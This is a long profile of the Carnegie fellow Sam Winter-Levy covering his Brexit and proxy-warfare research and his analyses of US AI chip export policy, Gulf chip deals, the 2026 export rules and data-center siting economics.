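# Sam Winter-Levy: education, journalism and work on AI and geopolitics at the Carnegie Endowment

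## Education, journalism and research on proxy warfare

Sam Winter-Levy is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, where he studies the geopolitics of artificial intelligence. Much of his work concerns access to AI chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell series, which are built for the parallel calculation needed to train and run AI models. A country's computing power for AI, or compute, depends mainly on how many of these chips it has and how good they are. Governments restrict the trade through export controls, which forbid the sale of certain goods or technology abroad or require a license for it.

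His degrees are in literature and political science, with a spell of journalism in between.

### Oxford, Harvard and the magazines

Winter-Levy graduated from Oxford with first-class honors in English literature, according to his Carnegie Endowment biography. His Just Security biography dates his time as the Michael Von Clemm Fellow at Harvard to 2014–15. Before starting a doctorate, he wrote for The Economist and was a staff editor at Foreign Affairs, according to his Irregular Warfare Initiative biography. None of his published biographies gives dates for his Oxford degree, his time at The Economist or his doctorate, or describes the argument and method of his dissertation.

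Sam Winter-Levy's contributor page at the London Review of Books lists two blog posts from 2016, neither about war or technology, and describes him as an assistant editor at Foreign Affairs, presumably the job he held before he became a staff editor. In April he wrote about how few women American television programs invited as analysts to discuss the presidential election, using counts by a monitoring project called GenderAvenger. In the week that began on February 29, Anderson Cooper's program on CNN had 48 men and 46 women. MSNBC's Morning Joe had 138 men and 29 women, and Fox & Friends had 51 men and eight women.

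The lighter August post, *Sex, pigeons and vengeful massage therapists* (Lalwani and Winter-Levy, 2016), collected the excuses of athletes who had failed drug tests. One American sprinter blamed his high testosterone on five beers and his wife's birthday. Winter-Levy's freelance work from before he joined Carnegie also appeared in the Boston Globe and Scientific American.

### A study of Brexit voters

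By March 2019 Winter-Levy was at Princeton, where he earned an M.A. and then a Ph.D. in politics. That month he and another doctoral student, Bryan Schonfeld, drafted *Policy or Partisanship in the United Kingdom?*, which the *Journal of Politics* published in 2021. The paper is about elections and is unrelated to his dissertation.

The paper addresses an old dispute in political science over whether people choose a party because they like its policies, or form a party loyalty first, often in childhood, and then adopt whatever positions the party favors. Ordinary elections cannot settle the matter, because a loyal Conservative and a voter who agrees with Conservative policy cast the same vote. Researchers can distinguish the two explanations only when a party abruptly changes its position on an important issue, which seldom happens.

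The British Conservatives reversed their policy on Europe in the summer of 2016. Before the referendum on European Union membership, 24 of the 30 cabinet ministers campaigned to remain. After the vote to leave, all five candidates for the party leadership promised to take the country out. In *Policy or Partisanship in the United Kingdom?*, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy treat the referendum result as close to random. Leave won by 51.9% to 48.1%, and the result would have been reversed if about 600,000 people had voted differently. Of 600 journalists, academics and pollsters surveyed three weeks before the vote, 87% expected Remain to win. If chance decided the outcome, it also decided the party's new policy, so researchers can study what followed almost as if they had run an experiment.

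They used an interrupted time series, which compares the same measure just before and just after a sudden event. Their data came from the British Election Study, which interviews the same people repeatedly. One round of interviews ended on June 22, the day before the vote, and the next ran from June 24 to July 4. Respondents rated their own and the parties' Euroskepticism, or opposition to European integration, from 0 to 10. Labour's perceived position barely moved between the two rounds (3.46 to 3.50), while the Conservatives' rose by 8%. Labour's stability matters because a simultaneous change in its policy could also have explained any movement between the parties.

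Voters did move. More than 8% of Conservatives stopped identifying with the party within weeks, and 4% of everyone else joined it. Among people outside the party, the pull of the new policy is plain:

| Euroskepticism before the vote | Non-Conservatives who then joined the party |
|---|---|
| 5–6 | 2.8% |
| 7–8 | 5.0% |
| 9–10 | 6.7% |

The evidence on departures is much weaker. Among Conservatives with the lowest Euroskepticism scores (0–1), 9.9% left, compared with 9.0% of those with scores of 4–5. Each extra point of Euroskepticism lowered the chance of leaving by only 0.3 percentage points. Most people who left in those weeks must have had other reasons or only a weak attachment to the party.

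The differences are larger in actual votes. Among people who had voted Conservative in 2015, each extra point of Euroskepticism was associated with a 2.9-point lower chance of leaving the party in 2017. Among those who had voted for another party or not voted, each extra point was associated with a chance of switching to the Conservatives up to 4.7 points higher. Other things could have changed voters' choices over those two years, and Schonfeld and Winter-Levy say they cannot establish cause for this part of the study.

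Party loyalty had some effect too. When Conservatives who called their attachment "very strong" saw the party move one point toward Euroskepticism, they moved 0.22 of a point. Less strongly attached supporters moved about 0.14. People who joined the party after the referendum also became more opposed to economic redistribution over the following year, by about half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Those who came from the UK Independence Party, which voters already saw as nearly as hostile to redistribution as the Conservatives, showed no such change. This is what one would expect if new members absorb the views of the party they join, but these people chose to join the Conservatives, and some may already have been moving to the right.

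The short gap between interviews protects the study from most outside events, but not from the referendum itself. By July 4 David Cameron had resigned as prime minister and the party had not yet chosen a successor. A pro-European Conservative who left that week could have been reacting to the new policy or simply to the defeat, and it is impossible to tell which from the survey.

Other scholars also dispute what kind of motive the study found. *Brexit as an identity* argues that the referendum created two new political identities, Leavers and Remainers, each with strong emotional attachments and hostility toward the other. On that view, a Leaver who joined the Conservatives was still following a group, as a party loyalist does, but a different one. *The limits of Brexit prejudice* (2025) likewise cites the Schonfeld and Winter-Levy result as a sign that Brexit identities had shifted party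 identities. The timing gives the original reading some support, since the study measured people's views on Europe before the vote, when the new identities had had only the campaign in which to form. The result is best read as evidence that party loyalty has limits. It is harder to say whether policy or a newer loyalty overcame it.

### Research on proxy warfare

Winter-Levy wrote his doctoral research on proxy warfare, which means fighting an adversary by arming, funding or directing someone else's forces. According to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he studied its strategic costs and benefits. In 2022 the project was titled "War by Other Means: The Politics of Proxy Warfare".

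That title appears in the announcement of his fellowship from the US Institute of Peace (USIP), an independent institute with a mandate from Congress. USIP chose 20 Peace Scholars for 2022–23 from 87 applicants at 52 American universities (USIP 2022). Winter-Levy was one of 12 funded by the Minerva Research Initiative, a Pentagon-sponsored program of university social science on questions relevant to national security (Department of Defense, *The DOD Selects 2023-2024 Minerva-USIP Peace and Security Dissertation Fellows*). The following year's awards were worth up to $20,000 each. He was also a fellow of the Princeton Center for International Security Studies.

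A few months before the award, Winter-Levy published an essay on the war in Ukraine in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defense. *A Proxy War in Ukraine Is the Worst Possible Outcome* (2022) begins with the benefits of proxy war to a sponsor. Local forces know the ground and the people, and they die in place of the sponsor's own troops and save it much of the expense. A government can also avoid a vote, a legal challenge or opposition from a public tired of war, and it can deny involvement if it has been discreet. Nearly half of all rebel groups since 1945 have had support from a foreign state, and over two centuries the likelihood that a rebel group would get outside help has risen from about one in five to about four in five.

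Having a proxy fight reduces the burden on a sponsor, but it also means the sponsor cannot simply give orders. Winter-Levy writes that the proxy may take risks it would avoid without a powerful backer, a problem economists call moral hazard. It may also spend the aid on its own supporters or lose track of the weapons. At worst, it drags the sponsor into the war the sponsor was trying to stay out of. Outside intervention also tends to make wars longer and more likely to start again.

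The National Interest's *Why States are Turning to Proxy War* recounts how the United States lost control of its Afghan ally, the Northern Alliance, after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The United States asked the alliance, made up mostly of ethnic minorities, to stay out of Kabul so that a force of Pashtuns, the country's largest ethnic group, could take the city. The Northern Alliance took Kabul anyway.

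Sending weapons risks less escalation than sending troops but more than sending nothing, so the value of a proxy war depends on what the sponsor would otherwise have done.

The Ukraine essay relies on this comparison. It was published on March 28, 2022, a month into the Russian invasion. President Joe Biden had said that the United States would not fight Russia in Ukraine, but Winter-Levy argued that Western governments were already fighting a proxy war there. They had sent more than 17,000 anti-tank weapons and were reportedly passing reconnaissance data to Ukrainian forces. He thought they should continue but were deceiving themselves about what it would involve. He warned that a proxy war would probably be long, and terrible above all for Ukrainians, and that Western governments might end up supporting unpleasant factions. Russia had already bombed a base 11 miles from the Polish border.

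Winter-Levy thought the alternatives to arming Ukraine were worse. A no-fly zone would almost certainly mean direct combat between American and Russian forces, and he praised Washington for refusing one. An easy Russian victory would be Vladimir Putin's fourth consecutive military success and would encourage a fifth. In his view, arming Ukraine made aggression more damaging to Russia, wore down its army and strengthened Ukraine's hand in negotiations. He expected the war to end in a settlement with "bitter compromises", and he wanted the Biden administration to match its aid to the risk of a wider war and to restrain local allies if necessary.

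Much of this rests on judgment. His figures on foreign sponsorship mostly cover rebel groups, whereas Ukraine is a state with a regular army, so past proxy wars are an uncertain guide to how long this one would last or how much its sponsors could control it. The essay also gives no way to tell how much Russia would have to lose before it was deterred.

Critics have challenged the word "proxy" itself. King's College London's *Is the war in Ukraine a proxy conflict?* points out that before the invasion most Western powers other than Britain were unwilling to give Ukraine military aid, because they thought it provocative or thought Ukraine's defense hopeless. On this account, it is hard to believe that any NATO government was keen for the war to begin. This is a good argument against the claim that the West engineered the war, but a weak one against Winter-Levy, whose definition requires only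 that a state send material help to one side while limiting its own part in the fighting. The United States clearly did that, regardless of what it wanted before the invasion.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Local Partners Are Not Proxies*, by a scholar of the wars in Afghanistan, Syria and Iraq, makes a second criticism that is more serious for Winter-Levy. It argues that the term "proxy" hides the bargaining within a coalition and risks exaggerating American influence. Winter-Levy grants part of this, writing that local partners always have goals of their own. Yet his advice to rein in allies and his hope that Western leverage would help bring about a settlement both assume that the sponsor has considerable influence. Ukraine was defending its own territory and had reason to fight on with or without Washington's approval. The more reason a partner has to fight on regardless, the less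 the moral hazard argument applies and the less a sponsor can do to end the war on terms it likes. The objection therefore weakens his advice on managing the recipients of weapons more than his case for sending them.

The Irregular Warfare Initiative, which published that criticism, is a nonprofit with ties to the US Military Academy at West Point and to Princeton. It brings researchers and policymakers together to study conflict short of large conventional war, such as insurgencies, cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns. Winter-Levy was its editorial director when the Ukraine essay appeared and now sits on its board.

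At Princeton he also won the George Kateb Preceptor Award for teaching, according to a biography on the site of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. The biography dates from his early period at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and says he was a Ph.D. candidate before he arrived there. The Irregular Warfare Initiative still lists him as a candidate, but Carnegie confirms that he has since received the doctorate.

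## The Carnegie post, co-authors and places of publication

Winter-Levy had joined Carnegie's Technology and International Affairs Program by December 13, 2024, when Carnegie published his paper *The AI Export Dilemma*. The program studies how to govern new technologies and limit their large-scale risks. Besides AI, it covers cyberattacks, cloud security, influence campaigns, biotechnology and access to digital services. Carnegie takes no institutional position on public policy, so the recommendations in his papers are his own and his co-authors'.

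Winter-Levy was first a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, which now lists him as a senior fellow. A Carnegie paper of June 8, 2026 still lists him as a fellow, so he was presumably promoted in the second half of 2026. He is also an adjunct lecturer at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, according to his Just Security biography.

### From proxy warfare to AI diplomacy

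Foreign Policy published Winter-Levy's article "Silicon Valley Hasn't Revolutionized Warfare—Yet" on September 20, 2024. Later that year he wrote about diplomacy.

*The Emerging Age of AI Diplomacy* begins at a government-backed AI summit in Riyadh in September 2024. Dancers performed in front of green computer code, and a digital avatar named Artificial Superintelligence One sang John Lennon's "Imagine" with a young boy. American and Chinese companies pitched their products next door to the hotel where Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had imprisoned hundreds of wealthy Saudis on corruption charges in 2017.

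The essay is about what the United States and two Gulf states, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), wanted from each other. The Gulf states hoped to use their oil wealth to build new industries before the world gave up fossil fuels. Saudi Arabia planned a $40 billion AI fund, and the UAE had launched an investment firm that could grow to more than $100 billion. American AI companies needed money and energy, which both countries had. Some officials in Washington saw a chance to offer American compute in return for looser ties with China and a stronger coalition against Iran.

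Such a deal would raise the same control problem he had described in proxy wars. The comparison is imperfect because a Gulf state pays for its chips, while a proxy usually gets its weapons for free.

### Three visions of AI exports

For *The AI Export Dilemma*, Winter-Levy spent three months conducting dozens of interviews about how widely the United States should share its AI technology. He spoke with companies, academics and policymakers across the American political spectrum, and with foreign officials and analysts in places such as Abu Dhabi, Bangalore and Riyadh. He sorted the answers into strategies of control, diffusion and leverage. He calls these groupings crude because the same person may want controls on chips but none on software.

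Supporters of control would keep the most advanced AI within a small group of American allies. The group would include Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which matter to the supply chain. It would exclude India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the UAE. Washington would restrict exports of chips, large computing clusters and model weights (the numbers that store what a trained model has learned).

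Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for control in a June 2024 memo. He expected AI to speed up science enormously within a few years and alter the balance of military power. If he is right, a data center in the Gulf is a strategic asset in a foreign country. The host government could steal model weights or seize the building, much as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Winter-Levy adds that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014–15 and stole sensitive information, which would have been easier on Saudi soil.

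Some people favor control for safety reasons. The United States and China already have reasons to skimp on testing to stay ahead, and exporting large clusters could add a third or fourth competitor.

Supporters of diffusion think such a club would fail and hurt American companies. They want American AI in as many foreign markets as possible while the United States still leads, because a country that has built its services on one cloud provider will find it expensive to switch. Chipmakers, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz held versions of this view. Winter-Levy notes that some of it is self-serving, but there is also a political argument. Jacob Helberg, Donald Trump's choice for the State Department's top economic post, wrote that most countries would have to choose between American AI that respects privacy and free speech and Chinese AI built for surveillance.

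They also cite historical examples. American restrictions on commercial satellites may have helped foreign rivals grow, and British bans on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mostly shrank the market for British firms. More recently, Saudi Arabia, facing limits on American chips, put $400 million into the Chinese startup Zhipu AI. The textile example is the weaker guide, because a rival cannot quickly copy the concentrated supply chain behind advanced chips. Winter-Levy thinks this advantage is real but unlikely to last forever.

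Much of the disagreement between these two camps is about speed. If AI brings sudden breakthroughs, even a short lead may matter a great deal. Advocates of diffusion compare AI to electricity, which took decades to spread through economies and armies. The scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe have argued that such general-purpose technologies shift power slowly, through broad gains in productivity. Both sides could be partly right, since a model can improve within months while hospitals and armies take years to learn to use it. In that case, a short lead would matter more in cyberattacks, which don't require many people to adopt the technology, than in health care.

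Under a strategy of leverage, the United States would export the technology on conditions. Lennart Heim, then an analyst at the research organization RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI wanted the conditions to concern AI itself. A country that bought large amounts of American compute might have to report AI accidents, protect model weights from theft, check who was renting its data centers and keep a register of its chips. Others would ask for much more, such as a break with the Chinese telecoms company Huawei, military bases or support in United Nations votes. Winter-Levy's list of possible demands includes an end to arming proxies in civil wars.

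Bargaining requires a good estimate of what the chips are worth to the buyer. If Washington asks for too little, it gives up a strategic technology for little in return, and if it asks for too much, the buyer may go to China. Negotiations also take time. Microsoft complained about how long it waited for licenses to supply its partner in the UAE, the AI company G42, even after G42 had reportedly removed its Huawei equipment. And if each country gets a fixed quota of chips, everyone can see how much Washington trusts it, which led an industry source to call the system a "trustometer".

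Leverage is less of a separate strategy than the scheme suggests. A government can bargain over chips only if it can withhold them, so it needs many of the same legal powers that control requires. It also needs China to remain unable to supply good substitutes. Supporters of leverage therefore rely on the American lead, as the control camp does, and their position weakens as Chinese production grows.

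Winter-Levy did not choose among the three in 2024. He thought the Biden administration was moving toward leverage. He expected Trump to bargain too, but more over trade and diplomacy than AI safety, and perhaps not very hard with Gulf rulers Trump knew well.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers of access to AI chips. As the Trump administration prepared to drop it, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) applied nearly the same three categories to the decision in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, with "promotion" in place of "diffusion". They wrote that officials could keep the tiers and try to balance all three aims, tighten controls even on allies, repeal the rule without a replacement, or trade chips for concessions in separate deals with each government. The Trump administration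 rescinded the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

In *The Other AI Race* (July 2025), Lu and Winter-Levy urged Washington to help American companies sell AI to countries such as Brazil and Kenya in return for security commitments.

### Co-authors

Two of his regular collaborators worked on chip policy in the Biden administration. Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a lawyer, advised Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on AI, semiconductors and export controls from 2023 to 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, where he no longer works. His experience is valuable because chip policy depends heavily on how officials write and enforce the rules. But in May 2025 he was assessing a rule issued by the department where he had recently worked, which readers should bear in mind.

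Nikita Lalwani, also a lawyer, helped set up the CHIPS Program Office, which administers $39 billion in federal incentives for semiconductor manufacturing, according to the Carnegie Endowment. She then covered semiconductors, AI and export controls at the White House National Security Council, in 2024–25 according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. She is now at the law firm Jenner & Block and is a nonresident scholar at Carnegie. She and Winter-Levy wrote an essay on whether AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Lalwani, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy are all former Foreign Affairs editors. She is presumably the Lalwani with whom Winter-Levy collected athletes' excuses in 2016.

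Anton Leicht has worked in parliament, government and public affairs in Germany and the European Union, and the Carnegie Endowment describes his subject as the political economy of AI. He writes about middle powers, countries such as India, France and the United Kingdom that have economic or diplomatic influence but do not lead in AI. Leicht and Winter-Levy's *The AI Divide* (2026) considers how competition between the United States and China could leave most countries behind.

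Two younger researchers have also written with him. Teddy Tawil, a visiting researcher at Carnegie, works on the economics and geopolitics of AI. Carnegie says he previously worked at Sana, a company that makes AI for businesses, and on New York City's AI strategy. Marianne Lu is a technology and security policy fellow at RAND, according to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security.

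His largest collaboration outside Carnegie was *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions* (2025), with Gregory Allen, Georgia Adamson and Heim. Allen and Adamson were at the Wadhwani AI Center of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank that Allen later announced he was leaving. Allen knew export law in detail, and he and Goldston compared American allies' legal powers to restrict chip exports in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (2025). Winter-Levy had presented Heim as an advocate of leverage a month before the UAE study, in *The AI Export Dilemma*, his survey of the export debate.

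The four traveled to the UAE in late 2024 with a larger group of American scholars. They interviewed senior Emirati officials and executives of Microsoft and G42, toured a data center, and spoke to American and allied officials. According to CSIS, the UAE embassy in Washington suggested and arranged some of the meetings, though the group could decline them. Most of the people they met in the UAE had an interest in persuading Washington to approve more chips. In the study, the four disclose the embassy's role and give reasons to doubt some of what they heard, including G42's account of its break with China. The study is good evidence of what Emirati leaders wanted Americans to believe, but less reliable on what they would do once they had the chips.

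| Co-author | Main experience | Work with Winter-Levy |
|---|---|---|
| Alasdair Phillips-Robins | Commerce Department, law | Article on the AI Diffusion Rule; *The Compute Coalition* |
| Teddy Tawil | AI business, city government | *The Compute Coalition* |
| Nikita Lalwani | White House, CHIPS Program Office, law | Essay on AI and nuclear deterrence |
| Anton Leicht | German and EU politics | Essay on countries outside the AI race |
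| Marianne Lu | Technology and security policy at RAND | Article on promoting AI exports |
| Gregory Allen | Export controls at CSIS | Study of the UAE |
| Georgia Adamson | AI policy research at CSIS | Study of the UAE |
| Lennart Heim | Compute policy at RAND | Study of the UAE |

### Where he publishes

Carnegie usually publishes Winter-Levy's longest policy work on its own site, including *The AI Export Dilemma* and *The Compute Coalition*, a paper on where to build data centers. These papers are long enough to cover the licensing, finance and security details that officials would need to act on them. He also contributed to *America's AI Exports Program*, a report with recommendations for American policymakers. The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, published it on March 2, 2026.

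For general readers he writes essays, and *The AI Divide* appeared in Foreign Affairs, his former employer, in February 2026.

Carnegie publishes shorter pieces about current events on its blog, Emissary. Winter-Levy and Matt Sheehan used it on January 28, 2025 to explain the turmoil over the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. Two weeks earlier, he had written for Carnegie about the new AI Diffusion Rule. In September 2026, Emissary published *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, in which his colleagues Leicht and Singer (2026) answered questions about a possible slowdown. Winter-Levy also writes for Just Security, including articles on the UAE and on competition with China.

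He often discusses the same work on podcasts. In early 2025 he talked about export policy on Carnegie's The World Unpacked, and in March he joined Adamson and Heim on CSIS's AI Policy Podcast to discuss their findings on the UAE. In April, *How AI Is Reshaping the Global Order* (Momtaz, Ülgen and Winter-Levy, 2025) covered the misuse of AI and the ambitions of China and the Gulf states for a Carnegie Europe audience. In August he was on a Lawfare podcast about the Trump administration's decision to let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China in exchange for a 15% payment to the US government. He shared the episode on Bluesky. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation lists him at a public discussion on September 16, 2025 about bringing developing countries into an American AI alliance, the subject of his article with Lu two months earlier.

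## Chip sales to the Gulf and the location of data centers

In May 2025 Donald Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE and announced deals to sell them AI chips. The largest would reportedly let the UAE import the equivalent of 500,000 Nvidia chips a year. A fifth of the chips would go to G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, and the rest to American companies with data centers there. G42 and its partners planned a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually hold 2.5 million advanced chips, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*. At the time, the largest AI cluster in the world had about 200,000 chips.

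Days earlier, the Commerce Department had announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would also have let many chips into the Gulf but would have divided them among several companies. Under the rule, a foreign company with strong security could have bought compute equal to 320,000 Nvidia H100 chips by 2027, probably about a year behind the leading edge. Each trusted American company could have placed up to 7% of its compute in any one country in a broad group that included the Gulf states. *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) used these limits as a benchmark for the new deals.

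### Conditions for a good deal

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought selling tens of thousands of chips to the Gulf over two or three years would be a manageable risk. More than about 400,000 H100-equivalents in two years would put a Saudi or Emirati company on course to build one of the world's biggest data centers. A million by 2027, the scale then under discussion for G42, could be enough for the world's largest training cluster. They acknowledged that even tens of thousands of chips would allow some worrying work, such as modeling nuclear weapons, but thought a stricter limit would be impractical because customers can already rent that much compute remotely.

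They wanted the chips divided among several companies, preferably subsidiaries of American firms or joint ventures with them. A government that wanted to train one very large model would then have to seize and combine several companies' data centers, and Washington would have an American company to hold responsible. Buyers would have to cut their ownership ties to China, remove Huawei equipment, ask permission before passing chips on, and regularly report where the chips were.

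Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would bar Chinese customers from using exported chips remotely to train advanced models or for military and intelligence work, but would not shut them out of foreign cloud services altogether. They thought Chinese dependence on foreign clouds had some benefit for the United States, and feared that a complete ban would split the internet further. A rented chip also stays outside China, where its owner can cut the customer off.

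In return, the Gulf states would limit their investment in Chinese AI and semiconductors. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy gave much less weight to Gulf promises to invest in the United States, because such pledges often include projects already under way. Washington could enforce the terms by refusing future licenses. AI chips last only three to five years, so this threat would be serious as long as the buyer needed a license.

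### The case for selling

Supporters of the deals spoke of a "floodgate of capital" for AI infrastructure and of pulling important countries out of the "arms of China". Gulf governments have oil money and energy, and they can override local opposition. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) accept much of the argument that the Gulf can build quickly. Emirati officials can tell state-owned utilities to serve a data center first, while an American developer may have to deal with several utilities, regulators, landowners and local governments. A data center in the Gulf can also serve customers in Europe and Africa. The deals would also tie the Gulf to American technology, as advocates of diffusion want.

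Trump officials added that if the United States did not sell the chips, China would. This argument was weak in 2025, when China probably made only 1–4% as many AI chips as the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect 1–2% in 2026. Just Security pointed out that Malaysia's planned deployment of Huawei AI chips, the first outside China, involved just 3,000 chips. The claim about cheap energy is also doubtful, since *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that energy is cheaper in the United States. The better reasons for selling are Gulf capital, fast construction and the long-term value of keeping the region on American technology.

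### The July 2026 rule

Chip exports to the UAE and Saudi Arabia moved slowly after Trump's tour because older rules still required a license for every sale. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Blackwell processors for G42 and Humain, its Saudi counterpart. That was enough for a 100-megawatt data center in each country, but well below the level that had worried Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy.

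On July 14, 2026, the department published a rule that removed much of the need for licenses. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) moved the UAE out of two groups of countries that face extra restrictions over missile technology and chemical and biological weapons, and into Country Group A:5, the category of close American allies. UAE government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI, can now receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. Other companies there still need one.

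Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) criticized the decision later that month. Winter-Levy is probably one of its writers, because two of them had published the data center model in *The Compute Coalition*. The article's main objections were that limits on Chinese remote access, which were conditions of individual export licenses, disappeared for buyers who no longer needed a license, and that American officials would have less information and legal authority to protect model weights from theft. It also objected that Washington seemed to have won no new security commitments and no visible concessions on the UAE's ties to China or Russia.

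The objection about remote access was sound in July, but a later rule has addressed much of it. On November 19, 2026, the department began to require a license for chips destined for any data center, "wherever located", that gives Chinese companies a significant amount of compute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also covers data centers that take on such customers after the chips arrive. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power, which is roughly 760 H100s and a tiny share of what G42 hopes to buy.

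The November rule's summary does not mention the UAE, but the new control should still apply to G42. The July rule exempted approved companies from the ordinary chip license but not from a separate set of end-use restrictions, which now includes the new control. The control goes further than the limits Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wanted in 2025 because it covers most large-scale use by Chinese companies, not only training or military work, though it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. The November rule also formally removed the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations, 18 months after the department said it would.

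A rule of this kind depends on accurate information about customers. Exporters and data centers have to check who owns them, but a Chinese company could rent compute through a firm that hides the connection. License conditions that required regular reports would have helped American officials detect this. The July complaint about weaker oversight therefore still holds, even though the legal gap on remote access is much smaller.

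The July rule leaves Washington more leverage than Just Security suggests when it writes that companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027 unless the department gives notice otherwise. If they have not become American companies by then, they must apply to keep it. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42, which would give Washington more control over it. In November the department warned that it might downgrade the export status of countries that tolerate evasion.

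The complaint about concessions is harder to answer. The department justified the rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran, its investment of over $1 trillion in the United States and its controls on sensitive trade. The UAE had already done most of these things. Rewarding it may encourage more cooperation, but the rule is a poor bargain because Washington gave up its best leverage for getting anything else. Just Security also notes that, before the chip approvals of November 2025, the UAE's national security adviser spent half a billion dollars on a stake in a cryptocurrency business started by the families of Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing raises a fair question about motive but does not settle it.

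Other governments, starting with Israel and Saudi Arabia, will probably ask for the same treatment. The decision may not last. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026 and are likely to examine it closely, although the executive branch still writes the export rules.

### What a year's delay costs

Permission to buy chips is of little use unless a company wants to build in the Gulf. *The Compute Coalition* uses a financial model to estimate how much the same hypothetical data center would be worth in ten countries: Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. The data center draws 100 megawatts, uses Nvidia's GB200 chips and runs for twelve years.

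The model starts with costs. Computing equipment makes up about 80% of the initial spending and costs a similar amount everywhere, so cheap land or labor makes little difference. Phillips-Robins and colleagues adjust construction costs for each country, then add electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes.

They assume that each chip initially rents for $10 an hour and is busy 70% of the time, which brings in about $5,100 a month per chip and nearly $200 million a month for the whole site. The rental price falls as better chips appear, and the owner replaces the chips every four years. Revenue starts when the first chips have power, and the site reaches full capacity a year later.

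They then discount all future income and spending at 6% a year, so that $100 due in a year counts as about $94 now. To this they add what the business would be worth after year twelve, which they estimate at eight times its average annual operating earnings. They do the calculation for a site that burns gas until it gets a grid connection and for one that waits for the grid, then average the two results.

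In the United States the result is about $10 billion. A year's delay pushes every payment back by a year, and $10 billion divided by 1.06 is $9.43 billion, a loss of about $570 million. The full model gives $543 million, which the paper rounds to $550 million. Other setbacks cost less:

| Change to the US data center | Loss in value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
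| Loss of typical state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

The paper therefore treats time to power, the wait from project approval until chips are running, as more important than energy prices or tax breaks. The result of this rough calculation depends heavily on the 6% rate. If anything, an AI developer loses more than the calculation suggests, because it may fall behind its rivals while it waits.

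The order in the table may not hold everywhere. Industrial electricity costs about three times as much in Britain as in the United States, so a doubling of the price there could easily cost more than a year's delay would.

### How fast each country builds

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate time to power at 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. The UAE ranks first overall, with a site worth 3.5% more than an American one. If American projects took a year longer, the United States would fall from second to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India.

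American projects take only two months longer to get power than projects in the UAE, but they would have to speed up by nine months to overtake the UAE. Taxes and other costs must therefore account for some of the UAE's lead.

The timelines are also rough. For the United States, Phillips-Robins and colleagues had dates for 20 large projects, which took an average of 13 months if they relied mainly on their own power and 25 if they relied on the grid. The researchers raised these figures to 18 and 30 months because future projects will probably face longer queues. They have only moderate-to-low confidence in their estimates for other countries, and the UAE figure depends largely on Stargate UAE, the first part of the Abu Dhabi campus, which is still under construction.

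They call the model's conclusions tentative because much of the relevant data is private. A bigger problem for the ranking is the assumption that a data center earns the same revenue in every country. In the model, 5% more revenue raises a site's value by about 8.5%, more than twice the UAE's lead. They found that cloud prices in most of the countries fell within a 10% band, wide enough to reverse the order of the UAE and the United States. The large gap between the United States and Germany is more believable than the small one between the UAE and the United States.

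The Centre for the Governance of AI estimated the total cost of building and running a 100-megawatt data center in each of the two leading countries and found little difference. Its paper, *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?*, leaves out differences in how long large sites wait for a grid connection, partly because no one had yet built one of that size in the UAE. The two studies are compatible. If costs are about equal, the UAE has to attract companies with speed, subsidies or business opportunities, and it loses much of its appeal when construction slows down.

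### The Iran war

In March 2026 Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the UAE and damaged another in Bahrain. Amazon's servers in both countries were still offline in July, when Iranian missiles hit its Bahrain sites again. Iran's Revolutionary Guards have also threatened Stargate UAE. Satellite images suggest work there is continuing, but the war has disrupted ports, delayed materials and made it harder to recruit foreign engineers, on whom the UAE depends heavily.

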